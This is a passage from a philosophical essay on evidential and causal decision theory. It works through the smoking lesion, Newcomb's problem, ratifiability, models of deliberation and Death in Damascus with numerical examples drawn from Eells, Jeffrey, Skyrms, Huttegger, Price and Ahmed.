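Of the 328 people who have the craving and smoke, 216 have the lesion, a proportion of 0.659. The proportion is the same among those who have the craving and refrain, at 54 of 82. An agent with the craving therefore has a 0.544 chance of cancer whether or not she smokes. Smoking scores 5 − 54.4 = −49.4 and refraining scores −54.4, so EDT recommends smoking by a margin of 5, as CDT does. If she lacks the craving, her chance of having the lesion is 0.051 either way, and smoking again scores 5 higher,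 at −3.8 against −8.8.

Noticing the craving is very bad news, because it raises her credence that she has the lesion from 0.3 to 0.659. But she gets this news before she chooses, and refraining would not lower that credence. The original table made refraining look good because most people who refrain never had the craving, but she already knows that she has it.

### When introspection is unreliable

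Suppose instead that she can only form an opinion about whether she has the craving, and that her opinion is right with probability r, whether or not she has it. Her mistakes have nothing to do with the lesion. If she thinks she has the craving, her act is further evidence about whether she is right:

P(craving | she thinks so & smokes) = 0.328r / (0.328r + 0.059(1 − r))

P(craving | she thinks so & refrains) = 0.082r / (0.082r + 0.531(1 − r))

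The numbers are the shares of the population who smoke or refrain with and without the craving. In the second formula, the share who refrain without the craving (0.531) is much larger than the share who refrain with it (0.082), so even a small chance of error has a large effect. With r = 0.9, about 127 people in 1,000 think they have the craving and refrain, and 53 of them do not have it. A woman who thinks she has the craving but refrains therefore has good reason to doubt her own report.

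| What she has to go on | P(lesion) if she smokes | P(lesion) if she refrains | EDT score of smoking | EDT score of refraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.566 | 0.132 | −42.4 | −14.9 |
| A report of craving, r = 0.9 | 0.647 | 0.404 | −48.5 | −35.3 |
| A report of craving, r = 0.99 | 0.657 | 0.621 | −49.3 | −51.6 |
| Certainty that she has the craving | 0.659 | 0.659 | −49.4 | −54.4 |

An agent who follows EDT refrains from smoking when her introspection is 90 percent accurate and smokes when it is 99 percent accurate, switching at about 98 percent. The threshold is nearly the same if she thinks she lacks the craving.

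The required accuracy also depends on the stakes. If cancer lowered her utility by 1,000 instead of 100, her introspection would have to be right more than about 99.8 percent of the time. The more dangerous the hidden trait, the more accurate the self-knowledge the defence needs. Experiments on human introspection bear on whether anyone knows their own desires this accurately. Even 98 percent is a demanding standard for any desire less obvious than a craving for nicotine.

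### When the trait also works outside awareness

Now let her be certain that she has the craving, but suppose that the lesion also affects people in a way they do not notice. Among people with the craving, 85 percent of those with the lesion smoke, compared with 70 percent of those without it. About 80 percent of people with the craving smoke overall, as before. Starting from a credence of 0.659 in the lesion, she calculates:

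P(lesion | craving & smoke) = (0.659 × 0.85) / (0.659 × 0.85 + 0.341 × 0.70) = 0.70

P(lesion | craving & refrain) = (0.659 × 0.15) / (0.659 × 0.15 + 0.341 × 0.30) = 0.49

Her chance of cancer is 0.576 if she smokes and 0.418 if she refrains. Smoking scores −52.6 and refraining −41.8, so an agent who follows EDT refrains even though she knows about her craving. The same would be true with a much smaller hidden influence. If 82 percent of the cravers with the lesion smoked, and 77 percent of those without it, EDT would still narrowly recommend refraining. Even if Eells is right that an agent's upbringing and genes overwhelm any effect of the lesion on how she decides, the lesion could still make a difference of five percentage points.

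It matters when the hidden influence acts. In a case suggested by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, it acts after the agent has decided, making her hand reach for a cigarette against her intention. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* describes Ahmed's reply, which is that the agent's real options are to try to smoke and not to try. Smoking may be evidence of the lesion, but trying to smoke is not, so EDT recommends trying. The commentary accepts this reply, and it seems right, because an agent can only choose what is up to her. But the reply doesn't help if the lesion acts earlier, for example by making people stop deliberating sooner, because then trying to smoke is itself evidence of the lesion.

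### Agents who do not know what they want

Lewis accepted in 1981 that a fully rational agent would not face a Newcomb problem, if being fully rational includes knowing oneself. He objected that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. The woman whose introspection is 90 percent accurate is such a person, and under EDT she should give up a harmless pleasure. Eells took this objection seriously. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes him as saying that a decision theory should ideally apply to "less sophisticated agents" too.

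Evidentialists can reply that idealization is normal in this field. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that when we compare the best versions of two theories, we may assume the agent has all the information she could have, even though real deliberation takes time and effort. Causal theorists cannot easily object to idealization in general, since Joyce's answer to the Psychopath Button also depends on an agent who uses all her evidence about herself. In the smoking case, however, CDT needs no idealization.

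Ahmed also argues, following the philosopher Paul Horwich, that using a decision theory involves self-knowledge, because someone who did not know her own credences and utilities could not apply the theory's rules. *Realistic Newcomb Problems* calls this confused, because an agent can choose as the theory requires without knowing her own desires, much as people speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar. Ahmed also suggests that the agent would discover her desire by deciding to smoke and becoming confident that she will. But this discovery comes too late to help, because smoking is still bad news while she is only fairly confident that she will smoke, and by the time she is certain, she has already made up her mind.

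Ahmed has another argument that requires less self-knowledge. Suppose that EDT tells the agent not to smoke. Suppose also that she knows that smoking would be worse news than refraining, and that if she refrains, it will be for this reason. If she then refrains, she learns only that she acted on that reason. She may conclude that she tends to follow EDT, but she learns nothing about the gene. So smoking was not worse news than refraining, which contradicts the assumption that it was.

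The commentary answers with a case called Smoking Lesion 2. The gene produces a desire to smoke so strong that people who have it would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither, so they all smoke, and do so rationally. The agent does not have the gene and would much rather avoid cancer than smoke, but she does not know either of these things. If she refrains, she can be confident that she lacks the gene, so EDT recommends refraining. Ahmed's argument does not apply to her, because she does not know how much she wants to smoke and so cannot tell whether smoking is worse news for her.

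The commentary expresses some doubt that this case is coherent. It is hard to imagine a person who cannot tell that she lacks an overwhelming desire. A milder desire would be easier to overlook, and the calculation with r = 0.9 shows that ordinary uncertainty about a craving is enough to make EDT recommend refraining. The example does show that EDT can recommend refraining even if the gene influences people only through desires that they act on rationally. Its agent fails only one of Eells's main conditions, that she knows what she wants.

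### Slips between choosing and acting

Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, grants for the sake of argument that the agent fully knows her beliefs and desires, though he does not think rationality obviously requires this. His objection uses van Fraassen's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the standard story, two prisoners separately decide whether to confess. If both confess, each gets four years, and if neither does, each gets one. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten years. Each prisoner is better off confessing, whatever the other does.

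Suppose each prisoner also thinks the other is so like him that they will almost certainly make the same choice. On a simple application of EDT, he should then stay silent, because his silence would be evidence that the other will stay silent too and that he will get a one-year sentence. According to the metatickle defence, once a prisoner knows the beliefs and desires from which he will choose, his choice gives him no more evidence about the other prisoner, so he should confess under EDT, as he should under CDT.

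Van Fraassen adds that a prisoner may choose to confess but fail to do so, and that whatever makes one prisoner slip is likely to make the other slip in the same way. A prisoner can know his beliefs and desires without knowing whether he will slip. If he decided to confess and then found himself staying silent, he would have good evidence that the other man was also staying silent. This is true however rare slips are, because the relevant probability is conditional on a slip occurring. EDT therefore recommends silence again.

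Eells and Sober reply that a rational agent should regard the direction of any slip as random. If he thinks that something will make his act match the other prisoner's however he deliberates, he should not treat his situation as a problem for decision theory. Armendt agrees about this extreme case. But slips can be correlated with the other prisoner's act without making deliberation pointless. A prisoner who nearly always does what he chooses still has reason to deliberate, and his rare slips, if correlated in this way, are enough for EDT to give him bad advice.

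Sobel doubts that van Fraassen's case is plausible. A stroke might prevent a prisoner from confessing, but there is no reason to expect the other prisoner to have one too. An evidentialist can also use Ahmed's reply and say that the prisoner's options are to try to confess or not to try. This is better than the reply from Eells and Sober because it answers the prisoner's question instead of dismissing it.

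### The popcorn problem

Sobel thinks the defence fails even for an ideal agent with perfect self-knowledge. In his example, a woman at the cinema very much wants popcorn, but she is almost sure the vendor has sold out. She is also almost sure that when there is popcorn, and only then, the cinema flashes the word POPCORN on the screen too briefly for anyone to see it consciously. She considers herself highly suggestible, so she expects to go for popcorn only if the signal has influenced her.

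Sobel gives no exact figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose that going is worth 10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there is none, while staying in her seat is worth −5 if there is popcorn and 0 if there is none. She has a credence of 0.05 that she will go. Her credence that there is popcorn is 0.95 if she goes and 0.01 if she stays, which makes it 0.057 overall. Under EDT, going scores 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9 and staying scores about −0.05. Under CDT, going scores 0.057 × 10 − 0.943 × 10 = −8.9 and staying scores about −0.3, so she should stay. Sobel considers this plainly right because the agent is almost sure that there is no popcorn.

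Sobel then grants Eells that as she deliberates, her acts will eventually stop being evidence about the popcorn. If she follows EDT, she starts out leaning towards going. She takes this leaning as a sign that she will go, and therefore that there is popcorn. By the end she is nearly certain that there is some, and going has the higher score even though it no longer gives her new evidence. An agent who followed CDT from the start would lean towards staying and become still more confident that the vendor had sold out.

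This could not happen in the smoking case, because smoking is better whether or not the agent has the lesion. Once the act is no longer evidence of the lesion, EDT must recommend smoking, whatever the agent's credence in the lesion. In the cinema case, neither going nor staying is better in every state, so the right choice depends on her credence about the popcorn, which her own reasoning has distorted. Sobel suggests that tickle defences seemed promising only because philosophers had concentrated on problems with a dominant act.

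An evidentialist can answer that the woman has misinterpreted her leaning. If she leans towards going because of a calculation, then the signal did not produce the leaning, so the leaning is no evidence of popcorn. She would know this if she had a complete description of her beliefs and desires. Her credence in the popcorn would then stay close to 0.057, and she should stay in her seat according to EDT. This is a good reply if she can tell what prompted her leaning. But Sobel's signal works below awareness, and she may not be able to rule out that it gave her the idea of doing the calculation.

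### Taking both boxes

Eells applies the same argument to Newcomb's problem. Another chapter of his book, *Newcomb's paradox* (2016), says the problem has essentially the same structure as his earlier cases, although people's intuitions about it are less settled. The predictor must have detected something about the agent that influences her choice, and Huttegger considers it reasonable to treat this as a common cause. This cause led the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty, and now inclines the agent to take one box or two.

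If this common cause works only through the agent's beliefs and desires, and she knows what they are, then her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction. The expected value of two-boxing is then 1,000 higher than that of one-boxing under EDT, as it is under CDT, so she takes both boxes. For example, if her beliefs and desires are typical of two-boxers and the prediction is 95 percent reliable, one-boxing has an expected value of 50,000 and two-boxing 51,000.

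For Eells this is a success, but the argument does not help anyone who likes EDT because one-boxers get rich. Such a person needs a reason why self-knowledge should screen off the act in the smoking case but not in Newcomb's problem. One possible reason is that the story does not restrict the predictor to the agent's beliefs and desires. If she can also detect which decision rule the agent follows, the prediction depends on something that a description of those beliefs and desires leaves out.

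The stakes also make the defence far more fragile in Newcomb's problem. EDT recommends smoking in the smoking case as long as the act changes the chance of cancer by less than 0.05, but it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem whenever the act changes the chance of the million by more than 0.001. If the prediction is 95 percent reliable, the change is 0.9 without self-knowledge. Self-knowledge that removed 99 percent of that change would leave 0.009, so EDT would still recommend taking one box.

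Eells's basic argument does not explain how an agent would come to know herself this well. Huttegger points out that it is unclear whether the beliefs and desires in the metatickle are the ones she starts with or the ones she forms as she deliberates. Eells later developed a model in which the agent learns about her inclinations while deliberating.

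## Ratification and deliberation: learning about oneself while deciding

An agent who cannot describe her own desires can still ask what she would believe if she had already decided. Richard Jeffrey based a rule on this question in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). Newcomb's problem had convinced him that the act with the best EDT score is not always the right one, but he wanted to repair the theory without bringing in causes. His slogan, quoted by Sobel, was "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." Under his rule, the agent should choose a ratifiable act, one that still looks best on the supposition that she has decided on it.

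### Ratifiable acts

Suppose the prediction in Newcomb's problem is 95 percent reliable. If the agent has decided to take one box, she is 95 percent confident that it contains the million. Taking one box is then worth £950,000 and taking both is worth £951,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If she has decided to take both, she is only 5 percent confident that the million is there, so taking one box is worth £50,000 and taking both is worth £51,000. Two-boxing is therefore ratifiable, and Jeffrey's rule recommends it without the agent having to find out why she is inclined to decide as she does.

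The calculation assumes that once she has decided, the act itself tells her nothing more about the box. But people sometimes decide one thing and do another. Van Fraassen describes prisoners whose slips of this kind match, and they are as much trouble for Jeffrey as for Eells. Suppose a prisoner has decided to confess but still thinks the other man will do whatever he himself ends up doing. He expects about four years if he confesses and about one if he somehow fails to. Confessing is therefore not ratifiable, while staying silent is. The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can foresee slips. An agent who has decided on both boxes, and then finds herself taking only one, has good reason to expect a million. According to Sobel, Jeffrey defended his rule in 1981 but had changed his mind by the time he finished the 1983 edition. In its opening pages, Jeffrey concedes that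 the rule does not solve every troublesome case.

Sobel bases his own objection on the popcorn problem, in which a woman is almost sure that the vendor has sold out, but thinks that a hidden signal would send her to the lobby if there were popcorn. Suppose she has decided to stay in her seat. If she then found herself going, she would naturally explain it by the signal. With the figures used earlier, going would be worth about 9 and staying about −0.05, so staying is not ratifiable. Suppose instead that she has decided to go. Anything that stopped her, such as a stroke, would have nothing to do with popcorn, so her credence in popcorn is 0.95 whether she goes or stays. Going is worth 9 and staying −4.75. Going is therefore the only ratifiable act, even though she is almost sure that there is no popcorn.

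Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, works with a stricter definition that avoids both results. The agent supposes that she does A, notes what her credences in the states would then be, and uses those same credences to score every option. A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B:

Σ P(K | A) × U(A and K) ≥ Σ P(K | A) × U(B and K)

The left side is the EDT score of A. The right side is the CDT score B would have for someone who had just learned that she was doing A. For the prisoner, confessing is now the only ratifiable act. In the cinema, staying leaves the credence in popcorn at 0.01, where going scores −9.8, so staying becomes ratifiable. Going is still ratifiable too, so the rule permits the bad choice but no longer requires it.

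This definition requires the kind of causal judgement Jeffrey wanted to avoid, because the agent must first list the states that her acts cannot influence. Skyrms observes that an agent who has such a list can more simply choose the act with the best CDT score.

Some problems also have no ratifiable act. In Skyrms's example, a mean demon predicts which of two acts the agent will choose and arranges for that act to hurt her, by 50 if it is the first and by 100 if it is the second. Whichever she decides on, she would rather do the other. *Back to ratificationism?* points out that a rule for choosing among ratifiable acts gives no guidance here. Skyrms suggests that an agent who foresees this may as well take the act with the best current score and put up with the regret.

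### Leaning towards one box

Jeffrey's rule compares finished decisions, and does not describe how the agent arrives at one. The model that Joyce and Arntzenius borrowed from Skyrms, who proposed it in 1982, does describe this, and it can be run with EDT scores as well as CDT scores. If the agent follows EDT in Newcomb's problem, and V stands for an act's EDT score, then:

rate of change of P(two-box) is proportional to V(two-box) − V(one-box)

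Let g be the gap between P(million | one-box) and P(million | two-box). The difference between the scores depends only on g:

V(one-box) − V(two-box) = 1,000,000 × g − 1,000

She therefore leans towards one box whenever g is above 0.001. If g stays at 0.9 while she deliberates, she ends up certain that she will take one box. But on Eells's view she learns about her beliefs and desires as she deliberates, so her act should gradually stop being evidence and g should shrink. Skyrms grants this and assumes that g falls smoothly to zero as she becomes certain of either act, since an agent who already knows what she will do learns little from doing it.

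Even so, she need not end up taking both boxes. For illustration, let p be her credence that she will take both, and let g be 3.6 × p × (1 − p), which is 0.9 when she is undecided (p = 0.5).

| Credence that she will take both boxes | Gap g | Advantage of one-boxing (£) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 899,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.324 | 323,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.0356 | 34,640 |
| 0.001 | 0.0036 | 2,596 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00036 | −640 |

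If she starts undecided, she leans towards one box, and her credence that she will take both falls to about 0.00028, where the two acts tie. She stays there because, if her credence fell any lower, two-boxing would score higher and her credence would rise again. She becomes certain of taking both boxes only if she starts out more than 99.97 percent sure that she will. Otherwise she ends up nearly sure of taking one box but, in a phrase of Skyrms's that Huttegger quotes, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

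The same happens to the smoker, though less dramatically. If her probability of cancer differs by 0.325 between her two acts when she is undecided, and this gap shrinks in the same way, she settles at a credence of about 0.04 that she will smoke. In both cases deliberation stops while the act is still evidence of the hidden cause, because the evidence then exactly offsets the attraction of the other act.

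Eells replied in 1984 with a model in which the agent also feels some urgency to act. The sooner she wants a decision, the more she avoids staying undecided late in deliberation, and Eells argued that she would then take both boxes. Huttegger objects that an agent's preferences do not express how hasty or slow she is, and that Eells has therefore in effect devised a new decision theory instead of defending the old one. He also doubts that urgency alone leads to two-boxing. This second objection seems more damaging, because an agent who is 99.97 percent sure that she will take one box, and who has to act now, has no obvious reason to take two.

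### Making the act uninformative

Huttegger thinks Skyrms was wrong to tie the gap between P(million | one-box) and P(million | two-box) to the agent's confidence about what she will do, because an agent can learn a great deal about her own beliefs and desires and still be undecided. He therefore lets the two probabilities change separately from that confidence. Under what he calls the independence dynamics, the higher one falls and the lower one rises as long as they differ. Once they are equal, they stay equal, and her act is no longer evidence about whether the box contains the million.

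The agent may still lean towards one-boxing at first. But the gap keeps shrinking even when the acts tie, and once it is below 0.001, two-boxing scores higher. She then leans towards two-boxing until she is certain that she will take both boxes. Nearly every starting point leads to this result. In the simplest version of the model, she also ends up with even odds on the million, which Huttegger regards as an artefact of a simplifying assumption. In a fuller version, she can become certain both that she will two-box and that the opaque box is empty.

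But she may need a lot of time. Suppose the gap starts at 0.9 and halves with each round of thought. After ten rounds it is below 0.001, and she begins to move back towards two-boxing. In the early rounds, one-boxing looked better by hundreds of thousands of pounds, whereas in the later rounds two-boxing looks better by at most £1,000. If the logarithm of her odds on two-boxing changes in proportion to this difference, she needs about 1,800 rounds to regain her initial confidence. If she is in a hurry, she will take one box, although Huttegger's idealized agent has all the time she needs.

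Huttegger argues that the gap should keep shrinking because an agent who finds two acts tied, but knows that each would still tell her something about the box, has not finished thinking. She may have more to learn about her own attitudes. Some tendency towards independence makes sense if she believes that deliberation produces this kind of information. For the gap to close completely, or nearly so, she must also believe that her final beliefs and desires will contain everything that her act could reveal. This improves on Skyrms's assumption because it explains why she should not stop at the tie. But the model does not specify what she discovers about herself in any given round, or why that discovery should bring the two probabilities together. It therefore shows only what follows if deliberation supplies the missing self-knowledge.

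The gap between EDT and CDT cannot close for at least one kind of agent. Skyrms imagines a nice demon who rewards the agent if he has correctly predicted her act, with 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. She is certain that he is right. If deliberation later raised her credence in an error above zero, someone could get a bet from her today for nothing that pays out if the demon errs, then sell it back to her tomorrow at a profit. She would be certain to lose money, so a coherent agent's credence in an error has to stay at zero. The EDT scores therefore remain 1 and 2 however long she thinks. If she nevertheless settles on the first act, the CDT scores are 1 for the first act and 0 for the second, so the theories still disagree when she chooses.

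Skyrms uses this to prove that no coherent model of deliberation in which these probabilities change continuously can bring EDT and CDT together from every starting point. He allows that evidentialists might rule out such starting credences as unsuitable. The argument also applies to an agent in Newcomb's problem who considers the predictor infallible. As long as she thinks she might do either act, the gap stays at 1, and EDT recommends taking one box.

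### Death in Damascus

Two-boxing is better whether or not the million is there, so the agent only needs to make the gap small enough. Khan asks what happens when neither act is better in every state. Her example is Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced to decision theory in 1978. In Damascus, Death tells Tereza that he is coming for her tomorrow. His appointment book names a city, and she will die if she is there. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death predicts very reliably where she will be. She values surviving at 10 and fleeing at −1.

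| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

Suppose Death is right 99 percent of the time. Under EDT, staying scores 0.1 and fleeing −0.9, so Tereza should stay: she will almost certainly die in either city and may as well spare herself the journey. Under CDT, neither act is ratifiable, because once she has decided to stay, fleeing scores 8.9 and staying 0.1, and once she has decided to flee, staying scores 9.9 and fleeing −0.9. Deliberational CDT brings her to a tie between the two acts, with a credence of 0.45 that Death is in Aleppo. Khan gives the corresponding probability of fleeing as 0.474, but with these figures it comes to 0.44/0.98, or about 0.449. Khan takes this mixed act, which Tereza could carry out with a suitable chance device, as the causalist answer that deliberation under EDT would have to match.

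Let s be P(Death in Aleppo | stay) and f be P(Death in Aleppo | flee). The EDT scores are then:

V(stay) = 10s

V(flee) = 9 × (1 − f) − f = 9 − 10f

Staying scores higher than fleeing if s + f is more than 0.9, and lower if it is less. In general, if survival is worth a, death is worth b and the journey subtracts c, the two acts score the same when s + f = (a − b − c)/(a − b).

Khan then applies the independence dynamics. Tereza has no reason to trust one of her conditional probabilities more than the other, so s plausibly rises as fast as f falls, which keeps their sum constant. She starts with 0.01 and 0.99, which add up to 1, so the two probabilities meet at 0.5. At that point staying scores 5 and fleeing scores 4, and she becomes certain that she will stay. If she had started with 0.05 and 0.80, which add up to 0.85, she would have become certain that she would flee. Her initial credences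 therefore determine which act she chooses, and deliberation only makes her more confident.

In Newcomb's problem the tie depends on the difference between the two conditional probabilities. The independence dynamics reduces that difference, so Huttegger's agent ends up taking both boxes whatever path her deliberation follows. In Death in Damascus the tie depends on the sum of the two probabilities, which the most natural version of the dynamics does not change.

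Tereza can reach the causalist's mixed answer in only two ways. She may start with exactly that probability of fleeing and with conditional probabilities that add up to exactly 0.9, in which case deliberation contributes nothing. Otherwise, the two conditional probabilities must move at different rates, and her credence about fleeing must change at just the right speed to reach the required value when they become equal. Khan calls such a reconciliation forced. This matters less for Joyce, who would let Tereza do either act once she reaches the tie. An evidentialist who stays therefore does something he permits, though with a confidence his agent would not have.

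That confidence is suspect for another reason. Tereza ends up certain that she will stay, yet thinks Death is as likely to be in Aleppo as in Damascus. She began 99 percent confident that he would be wherever she was, and has learned nothing that counts against his accuracy. Skyrms notes that a coherent agent's present credence must equal the average of the credences she expects to have later, but Tereza's credence in Death's accuracy falls predictably from 0.99 to 0.5. If she remained confident in his accuracy, both s and f would drop to about 0.01 as she became sure of staying, and fleeing would then look far better. Newcomb's problem doesn't raise this difficulty, because taking both boxes is still the better act when the agent becomes sure that the opaque box is empty. So the firm answer in Death in Damascus seems to come from the assumption that s and f meet halfway, not from anything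 Tereza learns about herself.

### Credences about one's own act

All these models track the agent's credence in an act she is still considering. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn deny that a deliberating agent should have such credences, a thesis known by the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues from bets. Suppose an agent prefers taking both boxes, and somebody offers her a ticket that pays £10 if she does. She can take both boxes and collect, so she should be willing to pay anything up to £10 for the ticket. If her betting rate measured her credence, she would already be certain that she would take both. One-boxing would then no longer be a serious possibility for her, and she would have nothing left to decide. According to Levi, if agents had such credences, the only options open to them would be those they already considered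 rational, and principles of rational choice would never rule anything out.

Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that the offer of the bet changes how likely the agent is to act. Bets therefore measure this kind of credence badly, but the credence may still exist. Levi concedes that having one would not be incoherent. He and Spohn object that a credence is useless in deliberation if it plays no part in calculating expected values. In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek rejects the main arguments for the thesis, including the one from betting, and suggests many roles that credences about one's options could play.

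The Psychopath Button is one example of such a role. Joyce's agent uses her credence that she will press to adjust her credence that she is a psychopath, which she could not do if she had no credence about pressing. This seems a good answer to the charge of uselessness, at least for anyone who accepts that she should make the adjustment.

Joyce defends these credences as part of what explains a free choice. On his view, as described in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019), an agent's belief that she will decide on an act tends to make itself true, so she is entitled to hold it without the evidence that other beliefs require, and may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do. Joyce writes in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007) that she can create evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation between acts and states. She can therefore give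 herself evidence about a trait she cannot change just by making up her mind. Unlike an agent who follows EDT, she does not count this evidence in favour of the act.

Liu and Price argue that much of the dispute is about words. Frank Ramsey, who founded the modern theory of credences, defined them by the bets an agent would accept, and on that definition an agent has no credence about the choice she is making. Ramsey would call it a growing intention when Joyce speaks of a growing belief that she will do the act. Both hold that she settles whether she will do it rather than discovering it. Liu and Price add that a phone assistant with access to her history could still assign the act a probability while she made up her mind. A change of vocabulary does not settle whether she may use such a forecast herself. The philosopher Katia Vavova describes the thesis as the claim that it is irrational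 to take evidence about what one is likely to do into account while deliberating.

Some theories depend more than others on the agent having credences about what she will do. Levi argues that the usual Newcomb calculation needs unconditional probabilities for the agent's options, and concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. But Ramsey held that someone can have a degree of belief in q given p without having one in p. If he was right, an agent can calculate EDT scores, and check whether an act is ratifiable, without credences about what she will do. Without them, however, the models of Skyrms, Huttegger and Khan would have nothing to track, and evidentialists would lose the models' account of how deliberation makes an act uninformative.

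### What deliberation cannot reach

Huttegger sets that dispute aside and assumes that agents can have such credences, but he does not claim that deliberation always closes the gap. Deliberation may cycle without producing information. The agent may also believe that the predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions, in which case even complete knowledge of her beliefs and desires would not screen off her act from the prediction. Huttegger does not consider this belief irrational.

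He does think it puts her in a peculiar position. An agent acts with integrity, in his sense, if her choice depends only on her credences, her utilities and a decision rule that she accepts as correct. Someone who suspects a hidden influence has to regard herself partly as an observer would, and Huttegger limits the agreement between EDT and CDT to agents who have no such suspicion. He adds that an agent who follows CDT can also suspect that something other than her reasons is determining what she does. She takes both boxes anyway, but she "may choose correctly for the wrong reasons".

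This concession is large, because it excludes the smoker whose lesion influences her in ways she does not notice. Lewis thought decision theory should have advice for partly rational agents like her. Saying that she lacks integrity describes her difficulty but does not tell her whether to smoke. Deliberation only has to shrink the gap enough for EDT to recommend the better act, but if a hidden influence kept the gap at 0.002 in Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows EDT would still take one box, however long she thought about it.

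## Evidentialists who do not rely on the tickle defence

Eells and Huttegger start the smoker with the population figures and ask what she would have to learn about herself before she could set them aside. Other evidentialists think the figures never applied to her. In the smoking example, 57 percent of smokers have the lesion, but not all of those smokers decided what to do by reasoning from the table. If the woman reaches her choice differently from them, she may be entitled to ignore the statistic without knowing anything about her cravings.

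### The agent's view of her own act

Price (2011) argues in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* that a woman who refrains to avoid bad news about her genes has made a mistake about probability. He holds that EDT is the right rule, but that she has applied it to an observer's credences instead of her own.

He starts with a test that causal theorists can accept. Suppose a random device assigns each of the 1,000 people to smoke or to refrain. About 500 will smoke and 500 will refrain, and about 150 in each group will have the lesion. The probability of the lesion is then 0.3 given either act, so smoking scores −22.5 and refraining −27.5 under both EDT and CDT. So if the agent may treat her own choice as she would a random one, she should smoke according to EDT.

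Price thinks the nature of deliberation allows an agent to treat her act as independent of a gene. He takes from Frank Ramsey the idea that an agent regards her present act as an "ultimate contingency", which Price understands to mean that it is probabilistically independent of everything except its effects. He supports this with an argument adapted from Michael Dummett. Suppose the agent believed that some earlier state of her body settled what she was about to do, and that she could find out about this state before choosing. Once she knew, she could do the opposite. Price concludes that a free agent, while she deliberates, cannot take her act to be correlated with anything she might in principle know beforehand. That includes a gene, since a laboratory could test for it.

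Dummett's argument works well when a gene determines what everybody does, but less well when it only makes smoking more likely. In the example, 81 of the 300 people with the lesion refrain. If a woman learned that she had the lesion and refrained out of defiance, she would add one to that number, and smokers would still have the lesion far more often than other people.

It is also unclear what she should believe after smoking. If her credence in the lesion is 0.3 on the supposition that she smokes, it should still be 0.3 once she has smoked, unless she has learned something else. A doctor who knew everything she knows about herself would put it at 0.566. She can be right and the doctor wrong only if the lesion had no influence on how she decided, which Eells was trying to establish.

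Unlike the tickle defence, Price's test gives a reason to treat smoking and Newcomb's problem differently. Suppose the predictor is a seer who can foresee even the result of a random device. People whom the device assigns to one box will then be richer than people whom it assigns to two, so the choice still counts as evidence under the test, and Price takes one box. An ordinary predictor, who studies people's psychology, would not foresee random choices. Price's evidentialist therefore takes both boxes when she faces an ordinary predictor, even if people who choose one box for themselves nearly always leave with a million.

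Price defends one-boxing in the seer's case by comparing causation with chance. Suppose someone offers a woman a free bet on a fair coin. She wins $100 if she bets correctly on heads and $50 if she bets correctly on tails. Judging by the chances, a bet on heads is worth $50 and a bet on tails $25. But a reliable crystal ball shows that when she bets, the coin lands tails 99 percent of the time. A bet on heads is then worth $1 and a bet on tails $49.50. Lewis held that evidence of this kind should override the known chances, and Price thinks Lewis should have let it override causal beliefs too.

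Two-boxers can argue that if the woman bets on tails and wins, she would have won nothing by betting on heads, whereas a one-boxer who finds the million would have had £1,000 more by taking both boxes. Price denies that the million would still have been there. He proposes to define causal dependence as whatever evidential dependence remains from the deliberating agent's point of view. On this definition, taking one box affects what is in it, and CDT and EDT never disagree. He says causal theorists may keep their own definition, but they must then explain why causation in their sense should guide choice when it conflicts with the evidence. This is a fair demand, although two-boxers will answer that people care about causation because they want to make things better, not to learn that things are already good.

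*Egan and Agents* discusses Price's defence and offers an alternative that keeps the EDT formula but requires the agent to use equal, fictive probabilities of the trait given each act whenever the real ones would mislead her. This gives the right answer about smoking, but she must judge what her acts can cause to know when to apply it. *Did EDT get it right all along?* instead defends the verdict that most evidentialists try to avoid, arguing that one should make the equivalent of the one-boxing choice in medical cases too.

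### Ahmed's realistic cases

Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) puts the burden of proof on causal theorists. As Weirich (2015) summarizes the reasoning in a review of the same title, EDT is simpler because it needs no information about causes, so CDT is unnecessary if EDT also yields rational decisions. A causal theorist therefore has to produce a case in which EDT clearly leads to an irrational decision. Intuitions about Newcomb's problem are too divided to provide one, so the medical cases matter a great deal.

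Ahmed accepts the tickle defence for realistic versions of these cases, and backs it up with the argument described earlier that requires less self-knowledge. If someone insists that no feeling or desire reveals the gene's influence, an evidentialist can reply that the case is no longer realistic. Horwich, whom Price quotes, thinks intuitions about such contrived cases have no authority, and he thinks the same of intuitions about Newcomb's problem.

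This reply seems too quick, because causes that people do not notice are realistic. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* points out that, according to many popular psychological theories, people act on desires they are unaware of. Even a small influence of this kind can make EDT recommend refraining, as the earlier figures showed.

According to the commentary, Ahmed accepts one kind of realistic Newcomb problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma between people who think alike. Suppose Alice and Bob can each take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1 million if the other leaves it. If Alice thinks Bob will match her choice with probability q, then under EDT the expected value in dollars is 1,000,000 × q for leaving the money and 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − q) for taking it. Under EDT she should therefore leave it if q is above 0.5005, while under CDT she should take it whatever q is. Neither answer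 is obviously wrong, according to the commentary, so this case gives EDT's critics no clear counterexample.

### Which population?

Ahmed also discusses a man who wakes up without knowing the time and wonders whether to run to work. People who run to work are usually late already, but most of them run because they have looked at a clock. He hasn't, so he would learn nothing new about the time from his own running. He would be wrong to compare himself with them and treat running as bad news.

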